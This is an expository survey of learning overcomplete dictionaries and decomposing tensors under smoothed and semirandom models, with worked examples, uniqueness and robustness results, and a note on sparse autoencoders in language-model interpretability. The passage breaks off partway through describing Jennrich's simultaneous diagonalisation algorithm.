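# Learning overcomplete dictionaries from perturbed and partly adversarial instances

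## The dictionary learning problem and the range from worst case to random

Dictionary learning is the task of recovering a hidden set of directions from data points, each of which combines only a few of those directions. Engineers use it on images and speech, where it is also called sparse coding. Olshausen and Field first formalized the problem in 1997, according to *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018).

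What theorists can prove about dictionary learning depends heavily on how the data are generated. The problem is intractable for unrestricted data, but several fast algorithms provably work when the data come from a suitable random process. Real data are neither worst-case nor that random, so it is hard to know what either kind of theorem implies for them. Two models fall between these extremes. In smoothed analysis, an adversary (an imagined opponent who knows the algorithm and wants it to fail) picks the directions, and each one is then perturbed slightly at random. In a semirandom model, the adversary chooses which directions most of the data points combine, and the choice is random for the rest.

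### The model y = Ax

Dictionary learning models each data point as y = Ax. The dictionary A is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and each column is a direction in n-dimensional space. The vector x holds m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The learner is given many samples y and must recover A without access to A or any x. With N samples as the columns of Y and their coefficient vectors as the columns of X, the equation becomes Y = AX.

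Suppose n = 2 and m = 3, and the dictionary's columns are the unit vectors A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and A₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. If every sample is a random multiple of exactly one column, the data fall on three lines through the origin, and a scatter plot is enough to recover the dictionary up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. No data can determine these three properties, because the columns have no inherent order, and multiplying a column by a nonzero constant while dividing its coefficients by the same constant leaves every sample unchanged. Recovering a dictionary therefore always means recovering it up to these ambiguities.

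Standard tools can miss even this structure. Suppose the three columns appear equally often, each time with coefficient +1 or −1. The covariance matrix of the data is then exactly half the identity matrix, so the variance is the same in every direction and principal component analysis (the usual method for finding directions in data) cannot single out the columns.

The dictionary in the example is *overcomplete*, meaning it has more columns than dimensions (m > n). With a square, invertible dictionary, every y has exactly one x, but an overcomplete dictionary that spans the space allows infinitely many, and only sparsity can single one out. The set of columns active in a sample is its *support*, and the number of active columns is the *sparsity*, k, which is 1 in the example.

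The example no longer works when k is two. Because A₁ + A₂ = −A₃, the point (1/2, √3/2) is both the sum of the first two columns and the negative of the third. More copies of that point would not show which combination produced it. Theorems about dictionary learning rule out this ambiguity by assuming, in one of two ways, that the columns are sufficiently separated.

The simpler condition looks at pairs. A dictionary with columns of length one is *μ-incoherent* if the inner product of any two different columns is at most μ/√n in absolute value. In the example every inner product is −1/2, so μ is about 0.71. The *restricted isometry property*, or RIP, looks at larger groups. A dictionary is (k, δ)-RIP if

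(1 − δ)‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖ ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖

for every x with at most k nonzero entries, which is to say that A nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. The three arrows satisfy this perfectly for k = 1, with δ = 0. For k = 2 they need δ of about 0.29, since two of them can partly cancel. For k = 3 they fail outright, because A sends (1, 1, 1) to zero. The link to collisions is short: if two different k-sparse vectors produce the same y, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and A sends it to zero, which a dictionary that is (2k, δ)-RIP with δ below 1 cannot do.

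Incoherence implies a limited form of RIP. Expanding ‖Ax‖² gives ‖x‖² plus cross terms between pairs of active columns, and incoherence keeps those cross terms below (k − 1)μ/√n times ‖x‖². That is small as long as k stays well under √n/μ. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan cite the standard result that random matrices are RIP for much larger k, up to order n apart from a logarithmic factor. Several of the algorithms with proofs are only proven to work for k up to about √n, well short of that range.

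Even when A is known, finding the sparse x is intractable in general, but efficient methods exist if A satisfies RIP or is incoherent. That leaves the harder problem of learning A.

"Efficient" here means polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n and m. Trying every possible support is not efficient, since 100 columns with 10 active at once already give about 17 trillion supports. The number of samples must also be polynomial. An average over N samples is typically off by about 1/√N, so a learner with polynomially many samples can estimate the statistics of the data only up to an error of one over a polynomial in n. A procedure that recovers A only from exact averages therefore can't be used on real data. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) accordingly requires any method that works from such statistics to tolerate inverse-polynomial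 error.

### Feature directions in language models

Researchers who try to understand language models from their internals now use dictionary learning too. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, its *activations*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, sets out two hypotheses that together lead to y = Ax. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the strong version, the activations are approximately a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes far more of these directions than its activations have dimensions. If we also assume that any one input involves few concepts, the dictionary is overcomplete and the coefficients are sparse.

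The usual tool for estimating that dictionary is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. An encoder maps an activation to a vector of codes, usually several times longer than the activation, and a decoder multiplies the codes by a matrix to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute codes, which pushes most codes to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix are the estimated dictionary. Researchers typically fix these columns at length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all the codes and lengthening the columns to match. Older methods run a separate search for each data point's coefficients, but an SAE computes them in one pass, which makes it practical to use on a large language model.

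How well language models fit the equation is an open question. Barez and colleagues call the linear hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings and list known counterexamples. They also caution that single neurons may respond to unrelated concepts for reasons other than superposition, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. An SAE with readable features is therefore weak evidence that a hidden overcomplete dictionary exists, and even weaker evidence that the SAE has found it. The theory concerns what must be true of A and x for an efficient algorithm to recover A, assuming activations have the form Ax.

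### What the adversary controls

Answers to that question differ mainly in how much they leave to the adversary, and it helps to begin with everything.

In the worst case, the adversary chooses all the data. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for a vast class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Almost all theorists believe no such algorithm exists. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary that represents given data most sparsely is NP-hard even when m = n, and that under a somewhat stronger assumption no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a large factor of the best sparsity. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, proved that finding the dictionary with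 the smallest squared error is NP-hard even with two columns and only one used per sample.

In the fully random model, both the supports and the coefficient values are drawn at random. The dictionary need not be random, but it must satisfy a condition such as incoherence. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan review the results for this model. Spielman, Wang and Wright gave the first polynomial-time guarantee, for square dictionaries in which each column is used independently of the others. Arora et al. and Agarwal et al. then independently extended the guarantees to overcomplete dictionaries, and the algorithms of Arora et al. handle sparsity up to roughly √n. More elaborate algorithms handle sparsity close to n, but in general they take somewhat more than polynomial time. All of this work assumes that the supports are close to uniformly random. Any small group of columns must then appear together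 about as often as it would if the columns were chosen independently, which is plainly not true of concepts in text.

**Smoothed analysis** grew out of a puzzle about linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The simplex method, which Dantzig introduced in 1947, solves such problems by moving from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. It is fast in practice, yet for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, theorists have built inputs on which it takes exponentially many steps. Borgwardt, Smale and others proved that it is fast on average over random inputs, but the linear programs that people actually solve do not resemble random ones. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, first presented in 2001, Spielman and Teng (2008) combined worst-case and average-case analysis. They let an adversary choose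 any input, added a little Gaussian noise to it, and measured the expected running time for the worst such choice. They proved that for a version of the simplex method this time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the magnitude of the input.

Spielman and Teng compare the three measures in a short survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. Let T(x) be the running time on input x, and let r be a random input. Worst-case complexity is the maximum of T(x) over all x, average-case complexity is the expectation of T(r), and smoothed complexity is the maximum over x of the expectation of T(x + σ‖x‖r). The smoothed measure approaches the worst-case one as σ shrinks to zero, and becomes an average when σ is so large that the noise dominates the input. A good smoothed bound means that an algorithm does well on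 almost all inputs in every small neighbourhood. An average-case bound does not guarantee this, because a small neighbourhood contains a vanishing share of all random inputs, so the algorithm could do badly throughout it and still have a good average.

*Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to learning problems and changed where the noise is added. For dictionaries, the adversary picks A, and then each column receives a *ρ-perturbation*, which is independent Gaussian noise with expected squared length ρ². (Spielman and Teng measure noise per coordinate, so for a column of length one their σ corresponds to ρ/√n.) The data come from the perturbed dictionary, which is the one to recover. The vector x is still drawn at random, from whatever distribution a given theorem requires.

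Suppose the adversary makes A₁ and A₂ identical in the plane, so that they cannot be told apart. A perturbation with ρ = 0.01 moves them about 0.014 apart, and an algorithm has to handle gaps that small using resources polynomial in 1/ρ. Bhaskara and colleagues want the probability of failure to be exponentially small because the perturbation happens only once, and if it leaves a hard instance, the learner cannot get another.

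Semirandom models were developed around graph problems. They derive from Santha and Vazirani's model of imperfect randomness, in which each bit an adversary chooses has some probability of flipping. In *Some Tools for Approximate 3-Coloring*, Blum applied this model to colouring the nodes of a graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. An adversary decides whether to include each edge, and each decision has a small probability of being reversed. Blum and Spencer (1995) developed this "noisy adversary" for graphs with any number of colours and described it as a smooth transition between worst-case and random graphs. They showed that an algorithm can, with high probability, colour such graphs optimally even when reversals are quite rare.

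They also proposed a second kind of adversary, which starts with a randomly generated graph that has a hidden colouring and may add edges between differently coloured nodes. The colouring remains valid whichever of these edges it adds. In 1998, Feige and Kilian gave polynomial-time algorithms for semirandom versions of colouring and two other graph problems. In a later chapter on semirandom models, Feige calls such an opponent a *monotone adversary*, meaning that its changes should not make the problem harder. However, they often do make it harder for a particular algorithm, because they destroy some regularity of random graphs that the algorithm relies on.

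Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's model for dictionaries has a monotone adversary. The supports of a fraction β of the samples are drawn at random. The adversary sees those supports and chooses all the others arbitrarily. The coefficient values of every sample are then drawn at random, and the samples are shuffled. Every adversarial sample is a sparse combination of the same columns, so in principle it adds information. But β can be tiny, and an algorithm that relies on averages over all the samples will then mostly be averaging samples whose supports the adversary chose.

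| Kind of instance | Who chooses the dictionary | Who chooses the supports | Who chooses the coefficient values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Adversary (who may pick the data directly) | Adversary | Adversary |
| Fully random | Adversary, among dictionaries that meet a condition such as incoherence | Chance | Chance |
| Smoothed | Adversary, then a ρ-perturbation of every column | Chance | Chance |
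| Semirandom | Adversary, among incoherent dictionaries | Chance for a fraction β of samples, adversary for the others | Chance |

The two intermediate models relax different assumptions. The smoothed model keeps the coefficients random but places no condition on the dictionary before noise is added, so even repeated columns are allowed. The semirandom model keeps the condition on the dictionary but drops most of the randomness in the supports. Neither covers a badly arranged dictionary together with badly arranged supports, which is a limitation for language models, where both may occur.

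### Why NP-hardness does not settle the smoothed case

A little random noise in the input often does not make an NP-hard problem easier. Suppose an algorithm could solve every input after a small random change to each entry. Anyone with a worst-case instance could then add the noise themselves, run the algorithm, and use the answer as a nearly correct one for the original. If even approximate answers are hard to find in the worst case, no such algorithm should exist. Vijayaraghavan applies this argument to tensors, the many-indexed arrays that store higher-order averages of data. Breaking a tensor into its simplest components is NP-hard, and he thinks adding noise to every entry is unlikely to make it easier.

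The smoothed model of dictionary learning puts its noise elsewhere. Let G be the matrix of perturbations to the columns. The learner then receives

(A + G)X = AX + GX.

Simulating this perturbation from the unperturbed data AX would mean adding GX, which requires knowing X, one of the two matrices the learner is trying to find. Adding independent noise to each data point would not be equivalent, because GX uses only nm random numbers however many samples there are, and it shifts two samples with the same coefficients by exactly the same amount.

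In the three-arrow example, perturbing the columns tilts the three lines a little, but every data point still lies on one of them. If the points are perturbed instead, they scatter around the lines, and no dictionary of three columns with one active at a time can represent them exactly, because four points placed at random in the plane already need four lines.

So one cannot solve a hard instance by adding noise to it and solving the noisy version. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* that, for learning problems generally, known NP-hardness results do not limit what a smoothed guarantee can achieve when noise on the data cannot reproduce the effect of noise on the parameters. A similar argument applies to the semirandom model. Turning a hard instance into a semirandom one would require mixing in fresh samples with random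 supports, which nobody can generate without knowing A.

The smoothed and semirandom models also differ from the hardness proofs in assuming that a sparse hidden dictionary generated the data. Tillmann, and Razaviyayn and colleagues, prove hardness for the problem of finding the best dictionary for arbitrary data. Their hard instances encode graph problems and need not come from such a dictionary.

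This removes one reason for thinking the smoothed problem hopeless, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy, and any algorithm still needs a proof. Bhaskara and colleagues expect smoothed analysis to succeed where the bad instances are isolated and degenerate. Tensor decomposition fits this expectation. It is NP-hard in the worst case once the number of components reaches 6n, but it is tractable with well over 6n components when they are slightly perturbed and the tensor has enough indices.

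Random noise is harder to justify in hidden parameters than in inputs. Spielman and Teng could point to measurement error, since the numbers in a real linear program are seldom exact to the last digit. Nobody measures a hidden dictionary before it generates the data, so the only reason to assume it is perturbed is that its columns are unlikely to be in a worst-case arrangement. When those columns are directions that a network has learned, this is a guess about what training does.

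## Unique in principle versus recoverable from noisy data

The claim that data determine a hidden dictionary can mean three things, and writers often conflate them. It may mean that a particular dictionary is *unique*, so that no other dictionary fits the same statistics, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. It may mean that dictionaries are *generically* unique, so that the exceptions form a set of measure zero and a dictionary drawn at random from a continuous distribution is unique with probability 1. Or it may mean *robust recovery*, where a polynomial-time algorithm finds the columns approximately from input with inverse-polynomial error. Learning from samples requires robust recovery, but many of the most general theorems prove only uniqueness or give an algorithm that needs exact input.

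### Why two indices are not enough

The simplest informative statistics are the averages of products of two coordinates of y, which form an n-by-n matrix. If the coefficients in x are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, that matrix is AAᵀ, the sum of the m matrices AᵢAᵢᵀ. For any m-by-m rotation O, OOᵀ is the identity, so (AO)(AO)ᵀ = AAᵀ. The dictionary AO, whose columns are mixtures of the true ones, therefore fits these averages just as well, however many samples we have. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, and Bhaskara and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 work. Koiran and Oliveira (2025), in *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, prove that a matrix of rank 2 never has a unique decomposition into two matrices of rank 1.

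An array with three indices usually has no such freedom. Write a⊗b⊗c for the array whose (i, j, k) entry is aᵢbⱼcₖ. Such an array has rank one. Let e₁ and e₂ be the coordinate directions of the plane, and take

T = e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂.

Fixing the tensor's third index at 1 gives the matrix e₁e₁ᵀ, and fixing it at 2 gives e₂e₂ᵀ. Any weighted sum of these two slices is diagonal, and if the weights differ, its only eigenvectors are e₁ and e₂, up to scale, so we can recover the columns' directions by weighting the slices unequally. The second-moment matrix of the same two columns weights both terms equally. It is e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, the identity, which doesn't determine the columns' directions because every direction in the plane is an eigenvector.

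The argument extends to any sum of m terms uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ in which the uᵢ are linearly independent, the vᵢ are too, and no two wᵢ are parallel. Two weighted sums of slices have the form UDVᵀ and UD′Vᵀ, where D and D′ are diagonal. If U and V are square, multiplying UDVᵀ by the inverse of UD′Vᵀ cancels V and leaves a matrix whose eigenvectors are the columns of U. This is Jennrich's theorem, and its proof gives an algorithm. When some of the wᵢ are parallel, the individual terms are no longer unique, but Koiran and Oliveira show that the sum of the matrices uᵢvᵢᵀ within each parallel group still is.

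The theorem requires linearly independent vectors. An overcomplete dictionary has more than n vectors in n dimensions, so they cannot all be independent, and the theorem never applies directly to it.

### Kruskal's condition

In 1977 Kruskal proved a uniqueness theorem under weaker conditions. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. (Ordinary rank requires only one independent set of that size.) The three arrows from the earlier example have Kruskal rank 2, since any two are independent but all three together are not. Any dictionary with a repeated column has Kruskal rank at most 1.

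A sum of m terms Aᵢ⊗Bᵢ⊗Cᵢ is the only such decomposition of its tensor if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2m + 2,

where k_A is the Kruskal rank of the matrix with columns Aᵢ, and similarly for B and C. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, also give the extension to ℓ indices, due to Sidiropoulos and Bro: the ℓ Kruskal ranks must sum to at least 2m + ℓ − 1. No Kruskal rank exceeds n, so three indices allow m up to 3n/2 − 1, which is only slightly overcomplete.

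Moment tensors with more indices can uniquely determine more columns. Suppose again that each sample is one of the three arrows with coefficient +1 or −1, equally likely. The odd moments vanish, and the moment tensor of even order ℓ is one third of the sum of the ℓ-fold products Aᵢ⊗…⊗Aᵢ. At order 4 the Kruskal ranks sum to 8, but Kruskal's condition requires at least 9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, but here uniqueness does fail. The average of (u·y)⁴ is 3/8 for every unit vector u, so turning all three arrows by the same angle leaves every fourth moment unchanged. At order 6 the ranks sum to 12 and the condition requires only 11, so the arrows are unique. The average of (u·y)⁶ depends on direction, and is about 0.34 when u points along an arrow and 0.28 when u is at right angles to one.

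The example is simple because only one column is active at a time. When several columns are active, the moments also contain cross terms, which the learner has to remove before Kruskal's theorem or a similar result applies.

### Merging indices with the Khatri–Rao product

A tensor of order 5 becomes a tensor of order 3 if we merge four of its indices into two pairs and leave the fifth alone. Each merged factor is then the *Khatri–Rao product* of A with itself, written A⊙A, whose columns Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ have n² entries instead of n. In general, column i of A⊙B is Aᵢ⊗Bᵢ. If the m columns of A⊙A are linearly independent and no two columns of A are parallel, Jennrich's theorem applies to the merged tensor even though A is overcomplete.

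Whether the columns of a Khatri–Rao power of A are independent depends only on the inner products between them. The inner product of a⊗b with c⊗d is the sum of aᵢbⱼcᵢdⱼ over all i and j, which factors into (a·c)(b·d). Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable*, state the same identity for any number of factors. Let G = AᵀA be the Gram matrix of A, which lists the inner products between all pairs of its columns. The identity implies that the Gram matrix of the p-th Khatri–Rao power of A is G with every entry raised to the p-th power. The smallest singular value of a matrix is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix, and both are zero when the columns are dependent. So G alone determines how well conditioned every Khatri–Rao power is.

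For the three arrows, the off-diagonal entries of G are −1/2 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Squaring each entry of G changes the off-diagonal entries to 1/4 and raises the smallest eigenvalue to 3/4. The columns of A⊙A are therefore far from linearly dependent, with least singular value √(3/4) ≈ 0.87.

Incoherent dictionaries behave in the same way once the power is high enough. If the dictionary is μ-incoherent, the off-diagonal entries of the p-th power are at most (μ/√n)ᵖ in absolute value. No eigenvalue can then differ from 1 by more than the sum of m − 1 such entries, so the smallest is at least

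1 − (m − 1)(μ/√n)ᵖ.

This bound needs no randomness, but it may need a large p.

How fast the Kruskal rank grows depends on the dictionary. In the worst case, Kruskal ranks roughly add, and the Kruskal rank of A⊙B is at least min(k_A + k_B − 1, m). To see why, suppose that s columns of A⊙B satisfy a linear relation with nonzero coefficients. Then A_S D B_Sᵀ = 0, where A_S and B_S hold the corresponding columns of A and B, and D is the invertible diagonal matrix of coefficients. This product has rank at least rank(A_S) + rank(B_S) − s, so rank(A_S) + rank(B_S) ≤ s, which is possible only if s ≥ k_A + k_B.

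Some dictionaries do no better than this, and an exercise in Vijayaraghavan's chapter points to one. Its matrix A contains the 2n vectors of two orthonormal bases, e₁, …, eₙ and f₁, …, fₙ. The sum of the eᵢeᵢᵀ and the sum of the fᵢfᵢᵀ both equal the identity, so the 2n columns of A⊙A are dependent even though they lie in n² dimensions. If every set of n vectors in A is independent, A has Kruskal rank n and A⊙A has Kruskal rank exactly 2n − 1.

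This can happen even when the dictionary is incoherent. Let the eᵢ be the coordinate vectors and the fᵢ a Hadamard basis with entries ±1/√n. These entries are the inner products between the two bases, so the dictionary is incoherent with μ = 1, yet the columns of A⊙A are dependent. The dependence disappears at the next power, where the entrywise rule gives the Gram matrix a smallest eigenvalue of 1 − 1/n.

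For all A and B outside a set of measure zero, the Kruskal ranks multiply instead, so the columns of A⊙B are independent if m is at most n². For A⊙A the limit is n(n + 1)/2, because Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ is symmetric in its two indices. With n = 100 and m = 800, applying Kruskal's condition to A itself requires a tensor of order 17, which has 10³⁴ entries, even if A has the largest possible Kruskal rank, but order 5 is enough if the columns of A⊙A are independent.

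### What a measure-zero exception leaves out

The Kruskal rank multiplies generically because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. The columns of A⊙B are dependent only if certain determinants vanish, and each determinant is a polynomial in the entries of A and B. It is therefore enough to find one A and one B with a nonzero determinant. Choosing coordinate vectors as the columns of A and B, so that each column of A⊙B is eⱼ⊗eₖ with a different pair (j, k), gives such an example. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, use this argument for rank-one matrices. The argument proves the claim for almost all dictionaries, but it does not show how small the determinant is for any of them.

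A two-column example shows why this matters. Let A₁ and A₂ have length one and inner product c, with c between 0 and 1. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, so the least singular value of A is √(1 − c). By the entrywise rule, the least singular value of A⊙A is √(1 − c²). At c = 0.99, when the columns are about 8 degrees apart, these values are 0.10 and 0.14. For the tenth power, whose columns have n¹⁰ entries, the value is still only 0.31. In general, the p-th power increases the least singular value of such a pair by a factor of at most √p. But the columns are independent for every c below 1, so a generic theorem applies equally to c = 0.5 and c = 0.999999.

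Adding columns to a matrix cannot raise its least singular value, so the least singular value of a larger dictionary is at most that of its closest pair of columns. Tensor powers help a great deal when columns are dependent only because there are too many of them, as with the three arrows, but they hardly help when two columns nearly coincide.

Solving a linear system with least singular value s can multiply the error in its input by 1/s. If the input is estimated from N samples with error of order 1/√N, reaching accuracy ε can therefore take around 1/(sε)² samples. This is a hundred times as many for s = 0.1 as for s = 1. For s = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the factor is about 10⁶⁰, although the system is still invertible and exact arithmetic would solve it given exact input.

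Bhaskara and colleagues apply this point to earlier algorithms. Jennrich's method, combined with the fact that the Kruskal rank generically multiplies, can already decompose overcomplete tensors, as can at least one other approach, but both assume the tensor is known exactly. These algorithms rely on linear systems that have full rank when the factors are generic. Whether those systems can handle noise depends on their *condition number*, the ratio of the largest singular value to the least. Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that algorithms which assume an exact tensor are not useful for learning. To address this, they give a lower bound on the least singular value that holds with high probability after the columns are randomly perturbed.

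The condition number of a tensor decomposition measures how far the rank-one terms move when the tensor changes slightly and keeps its rank. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, prove that this number is at least the inverse of a weighted distance to the ill-posed decompositions, so a decomposition near them in this distance is always sensitive to small changes in the tensor.

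Such sensitivity is common enough to affect averages. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, prove that the expected condition number is infinite for a random sum of two Gaussian rank-one terms and, under a mild extra assumption, for most larger numbers of terms. A few extreme cases can make an average infinite, so this result does not imply that typical instances are hopeless. For two terms, the expected *angular* condition number, which ignores the scale of each term, is finite. This measure is more relevant to dictionary learning, where only the directions need to be recovered.

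An algorithm can also be more sensitive than the problem it solves. Jennrich's method replaces the slices along the third index with two weighted sums of them, and Beltrán and colleagues showed in 2018 that the reduced problem may be much worse conditioned than the original. They prove that every algorithm of this type is numerically unstable on some open set of tensors. Because that set has positive measure, a theorem about generic tensors cannot exclude it. In their experiments on random decompositions, these algorithms usually lost a few digits of precision. These results are consistent with the proof in Vijayaraghavan's chapter that Jennrich's method tolerates inverse-polynomial error, since that proof assumes well-conditioned factors, uses random slice weights and allows a polynomial loss of accuracy.

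### Kruskal's theorem with noise

Kruskal's theorem applies to exact decompositions of an exact tensor. An estimated moment tensor only approximates the true one, and the theorem doesn't rule out a good approximate decomposition of the estimate that is completely different from the true decomposition. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan proved a version of the theorem that rules this out.

The *τ-robust Kruskal rank* replaces the Kruskal rank. It is the largest k for which every set of k columns has least singular value at least 1/τ. Any dictionary that is (k, δ)-RIP has robust Kruskal rank at least k with τ = 1/(1 − δ). Having robust Kruskal rank at least k is a much weaker condition than RIP, because τ may be as large as a polynomial in n.

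Suppose the true factors have columns of bounded length and their robust Kruskal ranks satisfy Kruskal's inequality. Then any other m-term decomposition that has columns of bounded length and comes within ε of the tensor has factors within ε′ of the true ones, up to order and scale. Here ε is ε′ divided by a polynomial in n, m, τ and the length bounds. The other decomposition does not have to satisfy any rank condition.

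Kruskal's original proof uses a lemma for recognising when two matrices X and Y have the same columns up to order and scale. If they do, then wᵀX and wᵀY have equally many nonzero entries for every vector w. Kruskal proved the converse from a limited comparison of these counts, using induction over sets of columns. When the two decompositions agree only approximately, each step of the induction multiplies the error by about τn, and the number of steps is typically proportional to n. The proof would therefore need an exponentially small initial error, and so an exponentially large sample. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan found a different induction in which the error does not build up.

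Uniqueness alone does not guarantee that a reasonable number of samples is enough to recover the parameters. The paper's example is mixtures of Gaussian distributions. A sufficiently high moment determines the parameters of such a mixture, but Moitra and Valiant constructed two different mixtures in two dimensions that take exponentially many samples to tell apart.

The robust theorem still does not provide robust recovery, because it does not come with a fast algorithm. The search given with it takes time exponential in m² log(n/ε), multiplied by a polynomial in n. Polynomially many samples may contain enough information to determine the dictionary, but finding it this way takes exponential time.

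### Fast algorithms that need exact input

Recent work makes the opposite trade-off, giving fast algorithms but no guarantee against noise. For decades nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for decomposing tensors under Kruskal's condition. Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, presents one that needs only a weaker condition due to Lovitz and Petrov. This condition requires that, for every set S of at least two terms, the ordinary ranks of the factor matrices restricted to S sum to at least 2|S| + ℓ − 1, where ℓ is the order of the tensor.

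Verifying Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, but Sivan shows that the Lovitz–Petrov condition can be checked in polynomial time. After decomposing a tensor, a user can therefore certify that no other decomposition is as short. The theorem assumes that the tensor is known exactly and that real arithmetic, including finding the roots of polynomials, is exact. Sivan answers the question of speed that Vijayaraghavan listed as open in 2020, but not his further question of whether an algorithm could also be robust.

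Decompositions of generic order-3 tensors are unique well beyond Kruskal's bound, up to a constant times n² terms. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, give an algorithm that handles up to (2 − ε)n terms for any fixed ε > 0, where the previous best was 4n/3. They rearrange the tensor into a larger matrix whose rank, for generic tensors, is a fixed multiple of the number of terms. They also prove that no rearrangement of this kind works beyond 2n terms. Their analysis assumes exact eigenvalue computations, and they leave stability and robustness to future work.

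One of their subroutines finds rank-one matrices in a linear space of matrices. Dastidar and colleagues improve the analysis of that subroutine and can decompose generic order-4 tensors with about n²/2 terms, twice the earlier bound. They report a noise analysis of the subroutine only for spaces that contain no rank-one matrices, where the task is to certify that there are none.

| Setting | Number of terms | What is proved | Tolerance of inverse-polynomial error |
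|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3, Jennrich's conditions | Up to n | Uniqueness and a polynomial-time algorithm | Yes, for well-conditioned factors |
| Order 3, Kruskal's condition | Up to 3n/2 − 1 | Uniqueness, and a polynomial-time algorithm for exact input (Sivan) | Proved for uniqueness, but not for Sivan's algorithm |
| Order 3, generic factors | Up to (2 − ε)n | A polynomial-time algorithm (Kothari and colleagues) | Left to future work |
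| Order 3, generic factors | Up to a constant times n² | Uniqueness | Not established |
| Order 4, generic factors | Up to about n²/2 | A polynomial-time algorithm (Dastidar and colleagues) | Not part of this analysis, though related algorithms have robust versions |

When the factors are fully random, algorithms can recover more terms at order 3, up to about n³ᐟ² ignoring logarithmic factors. These algorithms search for unit vectors x, y and z that maximise the inner product of the tensor with x⊗y⊗z, because for random factors the maxima lie near the hidden components. Kothari and colleagues point out that this fails for slightly perturbed factors. The noise can be smaller than the adversary's original vectors by a large polynomial factor, so the original vectors still largely determine where the maxima lie.

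## Decomposing perturbed tensors with more components than dimensions

Overcomplete tensors with at least four indices can be decomposed efficiently, even from noisy input, if their components are given a small random perturbation. Bhaskara and colleagues proved this in 2013 for five or more indices by merging indices until a much older algorithm applied. Tensors with four indices need a different algorithm, and the three-index case was still open when the four-index case was settled.

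### The smoothed tensor model

The adversary chooses a tensor of order ℓ by choosing its components. For each i from 1 to m it picks ℓ vectors of length one, Aᵢ⁽¹⁾, …, Aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, in n dimensions. Each vector then receives its own ρ-perturbation, which we mark with a tilde. The learner receives

T̃ + E, where T̃ = Σᵢ Ãᵢ⁽¹⁾ ⊗ Ãᵢ⁽²⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ Ãᵢ⁽ˡ⁾,

and must recover the m rank-one terms of T̃ approximately. The array E is error in the input, such as the error that comes from estimating moments from a finite sample. It plays a very different role from the perturbation. The perturbation changes the components themselves, and the learner wants the changed ones, so a larger ρ makes the problem easier. E only obscures the answer, and the theorems require it to be far smaller than ρ.

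A dictionary does not quite fit this model, which assumes independent noise in each factor. Its moment tensors repeat the same column ℓ times, as in Ãᵢ⊗…⊗Ãᵢ, so every copy has the same noise. Bhaskara and colleagues handle this by splitting the n coordinates into blocks and using a different block for each index. Different coordinates of a column have independent noise, so the restricted copies behave like separately perturbed vectors. The restriction reduces the number of columns the argument works for by a constant factor, but Bhaskara and colleagues recovered most of this loss in 2018.

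### Simultaneous diagonalisation

The older algorithm underlies Jennrich's theorem. Leurgans, Ross and Abel published a version in 1993, and researchers in several fields have rediscovered it. It decomposes an order-3 tensor T = Σᵢ uᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗wᵢ when the uᵢ are linearly independent, the vᵢ are linearly independent, and no two wᵢ are parallel. Let U and V be the matrices with columns uᵢ and vᵢ. The algorithm has six steps.

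1. Shrink the tensor to m-by-m along its first two indices. The vectors obtained by fixing the second and third indices of T span the same m-dimensional space as the uᵢ, so we can rewrite T in a basis of that space, and then do the same for the vᵢ. With noisy input, the top m singular vectors stand in for the exact span.
2. Draw two random unit vectors a and b. Add up the slices of T along its third index, weighting them by the entries of a, to get a matrix Tₐ. Do the same with b to get T_b. Then Tₐ = U Dₐ Vᵀ, where Dₐ is diagonal with entries a·wᵢ, and T_b = U D_b Vᵀ.
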